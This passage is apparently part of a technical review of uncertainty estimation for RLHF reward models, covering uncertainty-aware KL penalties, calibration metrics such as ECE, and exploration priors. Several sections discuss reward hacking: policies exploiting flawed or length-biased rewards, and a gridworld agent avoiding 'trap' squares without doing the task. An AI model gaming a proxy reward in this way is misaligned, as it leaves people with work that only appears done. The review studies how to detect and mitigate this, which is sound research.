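Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and use its variance s² to set the strength of the KL restraint on each response:

maximize E[r(x, y) − β · s²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

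The paper states that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βs²)). This can't be right, because adding a constant to every reward changes that formula but not which policy is best. The exact solution is π_ref · exp((r − c)/(βs²) − 1), with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The experiments optimize the objective directly, so the mistake doesn't affect them. The corrected formula shows that the method pushes a very uncertain response towards 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability, whatever its reward. When the ensemble agrees about a response, the method barely limits how far that response's probability can move, which is dangerous if the members share an error.

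For their ensemble test, Banerjee and colleagues put ten linear heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone and trained 80 policies with the variance-aware method and 80 without. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The mean true reward was statistically the same, at 0.34 and 0.31, but the variance-aware method reduced the variance across policies from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share of policies that did worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%.

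The comparison may overstate how much the method itself reduces variation between runs. In the published algorithm, the ordinary version has a KL coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware version uses s², which averaged above 4 on benchmark responses. A policy that has to stay closer to its starting point will vary less from run to run. A control with the KL coefficient fixed at the average s² for every response would separate the effect of weighting by variance from the effect of a stronger overall penalty.

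In their other tests, a large language model produces an interval for each reward. Training draws a reward uniformly from the interval, and the evaluation uses the midpoint as the true reward, so the uncertainty is exactly right by construction. The method lowered the risk of doing worse than the starting model in all six tests, in one case from 36% to 7% and in another only from 48% to 41%. These results show how much the method can help when the uncertainty is accurate, but they don't establish whether a reward model can estimate uncertainty that accurately.

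*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses a prior to improve the reward, rather than to supply a standard deviation for a penalty. It describes each response by non-negative features and gives each feature a non-negative weight. Gamma priors push most of the features and weights towards zero. Non-negativity is a strong assumption, because it means a feature can only add to a response's reward.

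The prior clearly helped when labels were scarce or noisy. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known answers, the Bayesian reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In a best-of-n test with a gold model, only the ordinary reward model showed overoptimization.

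The paper's reinforcement learning gains are smaller than its reported averages suggest. Those averages rise from 62.8 to 75.0 for one policy and from 55.7 to 62.3 for another. But the eight benchmark scores printed for each starting policy average 67.5 and 62.1, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test. In a small blind comparison, two human experts preferred the first policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time.

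The paper also examines the effect of η, the weight on staying close to the priors. A weight of η has the same effect as tempering the likelihood by raising it to the power α = 1/η. This is the only one of these studies that varies the strength of an explicit prior.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the reported uncertainty. Every uncertainty penalty needs some form of this assumption. The method divides an action's estimated value by 1 + c·u, where c is a constant and u combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among annotators. Division moves every value towards zero, so it penalizes uncertainty only when values are positive. If c·u = 1, a value of 10 falls to 5, but a value of −10 rises to −5, which makes the uncertain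 action look better.

The main test is a gridworld with a goal worth 10 points and "trap" squares that give 4 points but don't serve the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. But its mean reward per episode was only 1.2. Its trap visits would have added about 11 points per episode, so it must have lost about 10 elsewhere. An agent that regularly reached the goal would have scored higher, so this one probably avoided the traps without doing the task.

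The annotators in this test are simulated, so the experimenter decides how much they disagree about the traps. The assumption that uncertainty tracks error also fails when all the members of an ensemble share an error, and when raters have a length bias, because more labels then reduce the uncertainty but not the error.

Another proposal, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), trains the reward model to output several quantiles of the reward, turns them into a prediction interval, and uses the interval's width in policy training. The interval has a coverage guarantee, but such guarantees normally require new responses to resemble the ones used for calibration, and optimization moves the policy's responses away from those.

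### What tuning k can hide

The studies varied many things, but rarely the assumptions that set the width of the posterior:

| Study | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Label noise, amount of data, model size, ensemble size, k, β | Backbone at each size, spread of starting weights, a single rater |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining seed, fine-tuning seed, model size, task, rule, β | Architecture, pretraining corpus, rater model |
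| Yang and colleagues | k, standard deviation or variance | λ, Gaussian shape, backbone, a single rater |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Policy, source of rewards, range of rewards | Backbone, number of heads, independent Gaussian errors in the theory |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* | Label noise, amount of data, backbone, η | Bradley–Terry choices, non-negative features |
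| Singha | Grid size, trap reward, annotation noise, penalty weights | Error bounded by uncertainty |

Choosing k by gold score can compensate for a posterior with the wrong scale. If every standard deviation is ten times too large, dividing k by ten gives the same choices as correctly scaled standard deviations would. If the rule penalizes variance instead, k has to be divided by a hundred. A good result at the best k therefore shows that uncertainty is larger on the responses that should be penalized, but not that its scale is correct.

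It can also hide a bad choice of λ, even though λ doesn't affect all directions equally. In the two-direction example, suppose that λ = 1 with k = 1 gives the right penalties, but the modeler has used λ = 0.01:

| Setting | Penalty on (1, 0) | Penalty on (1, 0.1) | Penalty on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, k = 1 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.01, k = 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| λ = 0.01, k = 0.1 (after tuning) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

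After tuning, the penalty on the familiar response is ten times too small, an error of only 0.09. The large penalty on the unfamiliar response is correct again. A gold-reward experiment would probably show no difference between the first and last rows.

Along directions where the compared responses never differ, the standard-deviation penalty is proportional to k/√λ, where λ sets the prior's width. Yang and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 30, which covers the same range of penalties in those directions as fixing k and varying λ by a factor of 900. But they used the gold model to choose the best setting, and a real project has no such model. Its developers would need people to judge responses from the optimized policy at several values of k, and they could also use those judgments to correct the reward model directly.

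They also can't copy a published value of k, because the right value depends on λ and on the units of the backbone's features, and both can change with the model. Theory doesn't supply a reliable value either. The worst-case formula in the previous section gives a variance multiple of 1/(2β), which is 50 when β = 0.01, but Coste and colleagues used 0.5 with that β. The discrepancy could mean that the ensemble's variance was far too large, or that the adversary in the formula should have had its own, larger β. We can't tell from the gold score which explanation is right.

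Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of k worked well. If performance hardly depends on k, it also hardly depends on the scale of the uncertainty, so the experiment is a poor test of that scale. They also selected k and β using the same gold score that they report, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well values chosen in advance would perform.

Tuning k can't hide an error that all the members share, because no value of k helps when the spread is the same for good and bad responses. None of these studies reports a more demanding experiment, which would choose k with one gold model and then test the same k with a different gold model and several values of λ.

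## Calibration tests on preference datasets

When researchers choose k by gold score, a good result doesn't show that the standard deviations are the right size. Calibration tests check the size more directly by measuring whether the reward model's predicted probabilities on held-out comparisons match how often raters chose each response. These tests don't require a gold model or policy training, so one study can compare many methods.

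### Predicted probabilities

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability, often ten, and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) · |actual frequency − average prediction|.

Suppose a model predicts with 60% confidence on 600 pairs and is right on 58% of them, and predicts with 90% confidence on another 400 and is right on 80%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052.

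The order of the two items in a preference pair is arbitrary, so calibration tests have to adjust for it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which compares five reward-learning methods on control tasks, always stores the preferred item second, so its calibration diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. With this method, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so ECE is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

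A low ECE is also weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts 70% for 100 pairs, while the true probability is 95% for half of them and 45% for the rest. The average is right, so the ECE is zero, but the model is wrong by 25 points on every pair.

### Bounds and confident answers

*RewardUQ* extends the test to intervals. Each response gets an interval of k standard deviations on either side of its mean reward. The upper bound on the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(top of y's interval − bottom of y′'s interval), and the lower bound swaps top and bottom. The bound error sorts pairs by lower bound and averages

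max(average lower bound − actual frequency, 0).

Upper bounds give the same number, because reversing a pair turns its upper bound into a lower one.

Extremely wide intervals have a bound error of zero, since only violations count. Intervals that are far too narrow also score surprisingly well. If every interval has zero width, the bounds equal the predictions, and the bound error is half the ECE, because each overestimate in one order is an equal underestimate in the other. With zero-width intervals, the model with an ECE of 0.052 would have a bound error of only 0.026. In the 70% example, bounds of 60% and 80% would have a bound error of zero and still miss the true probability on all 100 pairs.

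A third group of measures counts confident predictions. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. It combines three quantities into a ranking score: the accuracy A, the share C of pairs with confident and correct predictions, and the share F with confident but wrong predictions.

score = C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − F / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

The constant 0.2 is a compromise. At 1 the score would be C − F, and at 0 it would only compare how often the model is confident when right and when wrong. The compromise can still favor a model that is confident about everything, as two invented models with 80% accuracy show:

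| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy when confident | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate width | 40% | 4% | 91% | 0.37 |
| Zero width | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.40 |

The overlap rule also ignores the fact that two responses can share uncertainty. Under the earlier linear head with λ = 1, responses with features (2, 1) and (1, 1) have rewards that differ by 1, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.1, so the first response is almost certainly better under the model. But each reward has a standard deviation of about 1 because of the second direction, which both responses share equally. The intervals therefore overlap even with k = 0.5, and the rule counts the prediction as unconfident.

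### Four methods on RewardBench

*RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tests four methods:

| Method | What it trains | Source of the spread | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 two-layer heads on a frozen backbone | Disagreement among heads | 32B |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | Disagreement among adapters | 4B |
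| Dropout | A policy, by direct preference optimization | 20 random dropout masks | 4B |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen backbone | Laplace approximation | 32B |

The dropout method has no separate reward model. Its reward comes from the trained policy π, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt.

The researchers started with general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already tuned by their developers on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these models on UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). To choose settings, they used a validation set of about 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, and took the one with the best ranking score among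 the rest. They tested on RewardBench and averaged the results over chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods with a frozen backbone did much better when they started from a Skywork model than from a general-purpose model, where they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. Gains flattened as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

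Calibration looked good by these measures. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, which makes a low ECE easier to get. The *RewardUQ* project page lists upper limits of 0.10 for ECE and 0.04 for bound error across all configurations, but the paper's appendix describes these values as typical and reports a sharp rise in bound error for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model. A bound error of 0.04 is weak evidence for the intervals, since a model with an ECE of 0.08 would have the same bound error with zero-width intervals. A bound error below 0.01 is better evidence if the ECE is well above 0.02, but it doesn't rule out intervals that are much too wide.

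Measured calibration also depends on the source of the test labels. RewardBench pairs have known answers, but annotators often disagree about ordinary preference pairs. If a reward model correctly predicts that 75% of annotators will prefer a response, it would look underconfident on a benchmark that always labels that response as the right one.

### Why a frozen backbone depends on its starting model

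A frozen backbone fixes the vector z for each response, so a head can use only the information in z. If a general-purpose model's z barely reflects whether an answer is correct, any head will give two responses that differ only in correctness nearly the same reward and standard deviation. A reward model's backbone has already learned to arrange responses by what raters prefer, so even a linear head can use its features. Adapters and full fine-tuning can add missing features during training, so they depend less on the initial backbone.

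The improvement comes from a prior that the reported uncertainty doesn't account for. The Skywork models were trained on roughly 400 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback contains. That training shapes z, but the curvature matrix H is computed from only the new comparisons, with z treated as exact. If the Skywork data caused the backbone to miss a flaw, the head's standard deviation would not reflect the risk.

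### Priors inside the implementation

*RewardUQ* makes several further assumptions that act like priors. The head ensemble's loss includes a pull towards each head's random starting weights and a penalty that centers rewards on zero. Tuning set the pull to zero for two of the ten starting models and to the strongest available value for several others. Earlier sections showed that this pull determines whether an ensemble keeps any disagreement where the comparisons contain no information.

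The researchers call centering a crucial step, but the tuning switched it off for three of the ten starting models, so their heads could settle on different constants. Such differences also affect comparisons of raw scores. Banerjee and colleagues show that ten identically configured reward models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may come from different constants rather than disagreement about quality.

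For the Bayesian head, the tuned λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 depending on the starting model, which covers the whole grid of values tried. In a direction where the comparisons never vary, the standard deviation therefore ranges tenfold, from about 3 to 32. The multiplier k was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If the Bayesian head's posterior were exactly right, an interval of half a standard deviation on each side would contain the true reward only 38% of the time, so intervals that narrow make sense only as a correction for standard deviations that are too large for the purpose.

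The printed formulas also seem to give λ two meanings. The fitting loss averages over the n comparisons, which makes the prior precision nλ, but the curvature matrix sums over them, which makes it λ. If the code follows the printed formulas, then with λ = 0.01 and 62,000 comparisons, the mean rewards use a prior standard deviation of 0.04 and the uncertainties use one of 10.

The two-direction head shows what this and the dropped curvature weights can do. With 400 near-tied comparisons and λ = 0.01, the standard deviations would be:

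| Formula for H | Informed direction | Uninformed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w kept, precision λ | 0.10 | 10 |
| Weights w dropped, precision λ (as printed) | 0.05 | 10 |
| Weights w dropped, precision nλ | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Dropping the weights halves the uncertainty in the informed direction but doesn't change it in the uninformed direction, so no single value of k can correct both. Choosing between the two precisions changes the uncertainty in the uninformed direction by a factor of 20, and this factor grows as √n. The released *RewardUQ* package returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response, with these choices already built into the bounds.

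### Whether disagreement tracks error

A reward model's predictions can be well calibrated even if its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are poor. Gleave and Irving found this with ensembles of reward models, using a dataset of some 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each had a new random final layer. The researchers then fine-tuned each member's whole network on about half of the training pairs, counting each of those pairs twice. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data, although the reward models matched the human labels only 61 to 65% of the time.

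To test the disagreement among members, they needed to know the true preference probabilities:

1. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels.
2. They drew new labels at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities, and trained an ensemble on a subset of the data with these labels.
3. For each held-out pair, they measured the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.
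4. They computed the rank correlation between this error and the variance among members.

The correlation between estimated uncertainty and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and reached 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates are unreliable and explain at most 13% of the variance in error.

That may be too harsh, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1. A large standard deviation makes a large error more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose each error is Gaussian with exactly the stated standard deviation, and the standard deviations typically differ from their median by a factor of 1.6. The rank correlation is then only about 0.45. If they typically differ by a factor of three, it is about 0.7. Without knowing how much the true uncertainty varied between pairs, we can't tell how far 0.36 is below what a perfect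 estimate would achieve. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if every standard deviation were ten times too large.

Gleave and Irving also found that, with a budget of 4,096 labels, choosing pairs by the variance among ensemble members or by Thompson sampling did no better than choosing at random. They caution that they studied a single, fairly narrow task, and that drawing from a fixed pool of pairs may understate the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty.

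Later work supports Gleave and Irving's explanation that ensemble members are too alike when they start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues, who credit them with the hypothesis, found more diversity among separately pretrained models. Melikidze and colleagues report a more positive result, a large saving in labels, but their new selection rules are based on gaps in quality, so the saving doesn't show that disagreement now tracks error better. *RewardUQ* uses far stronger backbones than Gleave and Irving had, but it doesn't repeat the oracle test.

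### Other recent tests

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report calibration for reward models, using different definitions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* groups scores into bad, normal and good, and compares them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. On RewardBench, three 32-billion-parameter models had ECEs of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%, with accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91% respectively. The paper credits its tuning method with preventing overconfidence. However, a model that was always 95% confident would have ECEs of about 25%, 14% and 4% at those accuracies, so higher accuracy alone could produce a similar fall. This comparison is rough because the reported accuracy and ECE may not use the same labels.

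*WildReward* (2026) converts the gap between two scores into a confidence of σ(a · gap + b), fits a and b on half of a benchmark, and measures calibration on the other half. This is a sensible way to make the probabilities usable, but fitting a and b removes any error in the original scale before the calibration test. Like tuning k, it also needs labels for the kind of pairs the model will be used on.

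*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calibrates its intervals on a held-out set. For each held-out response, it takes a nested series of intervals and finds the narrowest one that contains the known reward. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90% coverage, it uses the 900th smallest of these widths for new responses. The procedure needs a numerical reward for each calibration response, which comparisons alone can't supply.

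Process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that these estimates are consistently higher than the true success probabilities. The errors are worse for weaker solvers, because the reward model doesn't account for which model is writing the solution. The paper's own calibration method largely removed the bias, but the alternatives it tested did poorly on competition problems unlike their calibration data. Calibration on one model's outputs therefore may not carry over to another's, including those of the model that policy training produces.

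A brief search found no calibration test of preference-based reward models on responses from a policy optimized against them. It also found no calibration figures published by developers for deployed reward models, though such tests and figures may exist.

### What ordinary pairs can't check

Test pairs usually hold the same features constant as training pairs do, such as the language of the two responses. The model's prior on such a feature doesn't affect its predictions on these pairs, so it doesn't affect the ECE either.

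The interval measures depend on that prior, but they don't test whether its width is right. The bound error doesn't penalize wide intervals, so it can't reveal a prior that is too wide. A tighter prior can raise or lower the ranking score. In the example with features (2, 1) and (1, 1), raising λ from 1 to 10 shrinks both intervals until they separate and the prediction becomes confident. This raises the score if the prediction is right and lowers it if it is wrong. For a model with 80% accuracy, a tighter prior raises the score overall when more than 70% of the newly confident predictions are right. Whether they are depends on how well the model judges the features that do vary, and the labels give no information about the size of the weight on the second feature. Tuning by this score can therefore remove the uncertainty that a penalty would need once the policy begins to vary that feature.

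A more informative test would collect labels where the priors disagree:

1. Train the reward model with several values of λ, or several spreads of starting weights.
2. Optimize a policy against each version, and stop at several distances from the starting policy.
3. Pair each optimized response with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and ask several new raters to compare them.
4. Check whether the observed preferences fall within the predicted range for the difference in reward, separately for pairs where the prior supplies most of the uncertainty.

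Suppose two responses differ by one unit along the uninformed direction. With λ = 1, the model gives a 95% chance that between 12% and 88% of raters will prefer the first. With λ = 0.01, it gives that range a 16% chance and puts most of the remaining probability on near-unanimous preferences. If many raters split 70 to 30, the reward gap is about 0.85, which is seven times as likely under the tighter prior (λ = 1). But one direction is a single draw from the prior. Estimating the prior's width to within 10% would require about 50 such directions, even if the same width were right for all of them.

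One version of this test needs no new labels. Researchers could remove every training pair whose responses differ in a known feature, such as language or the presence of a list, and then test the intervals on the removed pairs. This would check the prior only for features the researchers thought of, and an optimized policy may exploit others.

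## Experiments and theorems on exploration under different priors

Calibration tests use a fixed set of comparisons, but when the reward model's uncertainty helps choose which comparisons to collect, the prior affects the data as well as the posterior. The new labels may then correct a wrong prior or never test it.

### How uncertainty picks a comparison

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one reward function from the posterior, chooses the response it scores highest, updates the posterior, and repeats. It therefore chooses each response with the posterior probability that the response is best. Comparisons need two responses, so double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions and compares the highest-scoring response under each. If the two responses are the same, it redraws the second reward function until they differ, or picks the second response at random after a set number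 of failures. With an ensemble, each draw is a randomly chosen member.

Another approach adds a bonus of k standard deviations to the mean reward, which is the uncertainty penalty with its sign reversed. A third selects the pair of responses whose predicted preference probability varies most across the posterior, even if neither could be the best.

### Priors that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between response A, whose reward is known to be 1, and response B, which lies along a direction no comparison has covered. B's reward has a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1/√λ.

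| Prior precision λ | Standard deviation of B | Chance that Thompson sampling picks B | Average wait for the first try | Mean of B plus 1.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 46% | 2 rounds | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 6 rounds | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 44 rounds | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 32,000 rounds | 0.38 |

If B is better than A, the agent in the last row loses the difference in reward for 32,000 rounds. A bonus rule with k = 1.5 is more abrupt, trying B immediately in the top two rows and never in the bottom two.

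The opposite mistake, a prior that is too wide, corrects itself quickly because the system soon tries B. In the earlier two-direction example, a few dozen comparisons along the uncovered direction almost removed the difference between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) describe the same asymmetry in *Priors Matter*, where loose bounds make an agent repeat an action too often, while bounds that are too tight can stop it from ever taking the best action.

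The asymmetry has two limits. First, a narrow prior blocks exploration only if it is also pessimistic. If the prior put B's reward at 2 with λ = 100 and the truth were 0, the system would choose B and discover the mistake, though this would take about 100 tries if each try revealed the reward with noise of standard deviation 1. Second, a wide prior wastes few labels only when there are few things to explore. If a reward head has thousands of uncovered directions and the budget is 3,000 labels, a system with a very wide prior could use them all on directions that turn out not to matter.

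### A bound on the cost of a wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the loss for Thompson sampling. Nature draws the true rewards from one prior, and the algorithm assumes another. Let ε be the total-variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let H be the number of rounds (not the curvature matrix of earlier sections), and let B be the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two actions. Compared with using the correct prior, the expected total reward changes by at most

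2H²εB.

The proof has four steps:

1. On average over the data, the two posteriors differ by at most 2ε in any round.
2. Thompson sampling acts on a single posterior draw, so its choice probabilities also differ by at most 2ε on average.
3. Over H rounds, the probability that the two versions' histories diverge is therefore at most 2Hε.
4. A divergence costs at most B per round, or HB in total.

No algorithm can lose more than HB over H rounds, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H). This threshold is 0.05 for ten rounds and 0.0005 for a thousand. For rules that use n posterior draws per round, the bound is n times as large. Double Thompson sampling with up to 30 redraws can use 31 draws per round.

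These conditions are strict for a reward head. Priors with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01 on a single weight are 0.80 apart, so the bound is uninformative even for one round. If the priors' standard deviations differ by only 1%, ε is about 0.005 and the bound is informative for about 100 rounds. But if all 4,096 weights of a linear head have this 1% difference, ε is about 0.35 and the bound is informative for only one round.

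The bound can't be improved much in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is close to nH²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound, when there are many more actions than rounds. For most priors, the loss may be far smaller than in these worst cases. The theorem also doesn't capture the asymmetry between wide and narrow priors, since total-variation distance doesn't distinguish a prior that is too wide from one that is too narrow.

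In their simulations, performance depended on the prior's correlations as well as its mean. Each task had six actions in two correlated groups and lasted ten rounds. Thompson sampling with a standard prior (mean zero, no correlations) did worst. Learning the prior's mean from earlier tasks helped, but performance leveled off well below that of the correct prior. Learning both the mean and the correlations brought performance close to that of the correct prior, after 5,000 tasks spent on exploration.

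### A bonus that never leads to the better option

The theorem doesn't cover bonus rules. They always pick the option with the highest score, so near a tie an arbitrarily small change in the prior can reverse the choice. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove that one such rule can fail forever. Their method scores an option by

(1 − u) · (mean reward) + u · (bonus),

where u is the option's current uncertainty as a fraction of its initial uncertainty. An untried option has u = 1, so its score is the bonus alone.

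Their counterexample has two options that either succeed or fail, and uses the posterior variance as the bonus, with a multiplier of k = 1. Suppose the true success rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and the prior for each option is as confident as if it had already succeeded 50 times and failed 50 times:

1. Both options start with a score of 0.0025, the prior variance, so the agent picks one at random.
2. If it picks the worse option, that option's score rises to about 0.007 whether it succeeds or fails, because its mean reward of about 0.5 now counts a little.
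3. The agent picks the worse option again, and its score climbs towards 0.5.
4. The better option stays at 0.0025, so the agent never tries it and loses 0.4 per round.

This happens in about half of all runs. Ma and Lee attribute the failure to a prior that is confidently wrong, but the size of the bonus seems at least as important. With a uniform prior, the untried option's score is only 0.083, so an agent that starts with the worse option switches only if nearly all of its first tries fail, which has a probability of about 0.1%. To make the agent eventually try the better option, k would have to exceed about 6 with the uniform prior and about 200 with the confident one. The right k depends on the width of the prior, as it does with penalties.

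Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The confident prior is symmetric around 0.5, so even when the agent knows that the worse option succeeds half the time, about half of its draws favor the untried one. It can still explore too little if the familiar option's success rate is above the center of the prior. If that rate is 0.6, about 2% of draws favor the untried option. With a prior worth 500 successes and 500 failures, only about one draw in ten billion does.

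Ma and Lee also show that, for a broad class of priors and a suitably large bonus, the total loss is close to the best achievable. A wrong prior adds a term to the loss that barely grows with the number of rounds. For a Gaussian prior on a reward, this term is proportional to the prior's precision relative to the precision of one observation, so the term is larger for a tighter prior. The guarantee requires choosing the bonus to suit the prior.

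### Choosing comparisons for language models

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested these ideas with simulated raters. For each prompt, the small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses and an exploration rule picked two. The simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, then sampled a preference label from its Bradley–Terry probability. The learner was an ensemble of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen backbone, updated after every 32 labels. The researchers measured how often the simulated rater preferred the learner's best-of-100 response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response on 2,048 new prompts.

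Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about 3,000 labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. The best rule that didn't use uncertainty, which favors responses with high predicted rewards, did much worse. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference worked very well early on but much worse later, perhaps because it keeps selecting responses already known to be poor.

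One prompt shows why the width of the posterior matters. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but at some points both learners predicted the reverse. The ensemble's interval of two standard deviations extended above 50%, so double Thompson sampling kept exploring and eventually corrected its prediction. The rule without uncertainty hadn't recovered after 40,000 labels. An ensemble with a much narrower spread might not have recovered either.

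They maintained the spread between heads by pulling each one towards its own random starting weights. The pull weakened in proportion to the number of labels collected, much as a fixed prior's influence would. They tried five strengths of pull and three output scales, which control how much the heads differ. These settings are the closest thing in the experiment to the width of a prior. They tuned both settings for performance but don't report how performance varied with either, so the tenfold saving applies to a well-chosen prior.

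Finding that prior could take more labels than it saves. An exploration rule collects different labels under each setting, so each setting needs its own run to be tested fairly. Testing all 15 combinations with human raters, at 3,000 labels each, would take 45,000 labels, more than the 30,000 random comparisons that the method was supposed to replace. Developers could use fewer human labels by tuning on a simulator first, if the best settings there also work well with human raters.

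Dwaracherla and colleagues also measured the joint log loss on several labels for the same pair, which could help with tuning. This measure can distinguish the two cases in the earlier example of label noise. In the first, every plausible reward function gives a preference of 50%, and in the second, half give 95% and half give 5%. The probability that two labels both favor a given response is 25% in the first case and 45% in the second. The ensemble did much better than a single reward model on this measure, although the two performed similarly on single labels.

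### Later methods

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), extends this approach by updating the language model as labels arrive. In summarization tests with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, their method, SEA, needed only a half to a fifth as many labels as random pair selection to reach the same win rates. A version that kept the language model fixed, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

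Updating the language model probably makes the prior more important. With a fixed model, no exploration rule can select a kind of response that the model never writes, however wide the prior. As the model changes, its candidate responses start to vary in new ways, and the ensemble's spread along these new dimensions comes from its starting weights.

SEA's ensemble also pulls each head towards its starting weights, but the main experiments vary the exploration rule instead of the strength of the pull. The best rule depended on the goal:

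| Rule for choosing the pair | Quality of responses shown during learning | Quality of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Two posterior draws | Best | Worst |
| One draw, then the response with the most uncertain preference against it | Middle | Best |
| The most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

Two draws suit a live chatbot because users see both responses. Paid raters can judge poor responses, so the second rule makes better use of their labels. These results partly conflict with Dwaracherla and colleagues' finding that two draws gave a better final result than maximum uncertainty. One likely reason is that SEA also trains the language model on the chosen pairs, and two similarly good responses provide a weaker training signal.

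The method from Cercola and colleagues replaces the ensemble with a Laplace approximation for the last layer. It picks the first candidate using a posterior draw and the second using a weighted mix of two scores, one rewarding a high predicted chance of winning and the other rewarding uncertainty about the result. On a standard two-dimensional optimization problem with simulated preferences, its final error, averaged over five runs, was 44% lower than an older Bayesian method's. In a separate test with 38 runs, an equal mix of the two scores needed the fewest comparisons.

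That test varied how the method uses uncertainty, not the prior behind it. The mix also divides each score by its standard deviation across the candidates, so multiplying every variance by the same factor does not change the choice of the second candidate. This protects the choice from an error in overall scale, but not from a wrong λ, which mainly affects unfamiliar responses.

### Widening the prior where earlier data mislead

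Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, changed the prior directly. A simulated robot arm first learned from ten demonstrations in which the teacher had neglected one or two features, such as the distance to a nearby person. It then asked for comparisons, choosing each one for the information it was expected to give about the reward weights. The standard method kept everything it had inferred from the demonstrations. The informed prior treated three kinds of feature differently:

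- For well-taught features, it kept the estimate and uncertainty from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discarded the estimate and used a flat prior.
- For features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task, it kept the weight close to zero.

Over 20 configurations, the informed prior scored 13.0% better than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one configuration. Restricting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates. The informed prior also beat a version that focused questions on the neglected features but kept the original beliefs about them, so asking about the right features was not enough while the prior placed high confidence in wrong values.

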